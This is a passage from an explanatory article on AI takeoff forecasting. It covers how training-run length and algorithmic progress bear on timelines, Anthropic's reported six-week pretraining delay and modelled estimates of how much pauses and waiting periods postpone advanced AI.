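Sevilla and colleagues' formula suggests that companies would shorten their runs if they expected the change. When algorithms double in efficiency every month, the longest worthwhile run is about six weeks, so the 30-day column is a better guide than the 100-day one. But a sudden breakthrough could come after a company has already finished a long run.

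The exact numbers are not very reliable. Davidson calls the work a rough research note, and its text gives 100-fold growth in effective training over 200 days where its table gives 13-fold. The comparison between the columns is more useful. The AI at the start is equally capable in both, yet the forecast changes from 16 months to 10 because the first run was shorter. Training time affects takeoff here because it reflects the company's hardware and planning, so more chips would change the forecast again.

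### Anthropic's six-week delay

In November 2026, Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced the decision in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights, or parameters, from theft. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company was also moving more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to safety-related projects.

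The next day, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a model estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Even allowing for that, starting the run six weeks later delays the capabilities by less than 10% of that time.

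This is partly because research on algorithms continues during the delay. Suppose a 90-day run is postponed by six weeks. At Epoch AI's rate of threefold per year, algorithms would become about 13% more efficient in that time, so the postponed run could reach the same level in 79 days and finish 31 days late instead of 42. If algorithms doubled in efficiency every month, the postponed run would take only about 35 days and finish almost two weeks before the original one.

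Larsen and colleagues describe a similar effect in their analysis of a proposed limit on pretraining loss. While a company holds back its large runs, it accumulates unused algorithmic improvements. Once it resumes those runs, it can catch up quickly and may return close to its earlier path.

The company can also keep improving its existing models. A commenter on StanislavKrym's (2026) post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining some models and would now use its time and compute for post-training, which covers later training stages such as reinforcement learning. Nobody in the discussion could settle that, but chips not needed for pretraining can be used for other work. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that post-training alone can turn existing pretrained models into an AI as good as the best human AI researchers.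 If they are right, the date of the next pretraining run has little effect on when dangerous capabilities arrive. If the next big advance does need a new pretrained model, the estimate of two to three days is probably far too low.

It also matters that the delay affects one run. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using any new frontier model to develop more capable ones, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) adds such waiting periods to the AI Futures Project's model. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.

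| Measure | Milestone | Modelled delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | AI research fully automated | about 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Nearly all white-collar work automated | about 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
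| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90-day wait for every new model | AI research fully automated | about 2 months | Lifland |
| 60–90-day wait for every new model | Nearly all white-collar work automated | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |

A 14-day wait has a much larger effect than a single six-week delay because it repeatedly slows the feedback from AI to AI research. Retraining causes long delays in Davidson's toy model for the same reason. Even the waiting periods have a limited effect, since researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which Gould and Bostock say is only slightly behind. All these estimates come from one model with wide uncertainty, so their similarity is not independent confirmation.

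Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with Lifland's estimate, since a six-week delay can erase much of a company's lead over a rival while hardly changing when dangerous capabilities first appear.

### What a forecaster can learn from a training time

A reader who knows only that a model trained for 90 days can't tell how hard its abilities were to acquire, because the run could have used a thousand chips or a hundred thousand. If the developer also reports using 20,000 H100s, the reader can work out that the run took 43 million chip-hours, or about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the speed Meta achieved with Llama 3. The FLOP figure measures how much computation the developer's method needed and can be compared with other runs.

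The 90 days do measure how quickly that developer can turn a finished plan into a trained model with 20,000 chips, and a forecaster can adjust the figure for other chip counts. A similar run would take about a year with 5,000 of the same chips, and with 60,000 it would take 30 days if scaling were perfect, or somewhat longer in practice. To predict the developer's next release, the forecaster would also need to know how large the next run will be, how many chips other work will occupy, and how long the research before the run will take.

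The adjusted time is the right measure for some purposes. *empirical evidence against the longest training run* gives the example of inspectors who visit data centres to check for forbidden training runs. If they come every two months, at least one visit will fall during a 90-day run on 20,000 chips. On 60,000 chips, the same run could start and finish between two visits.
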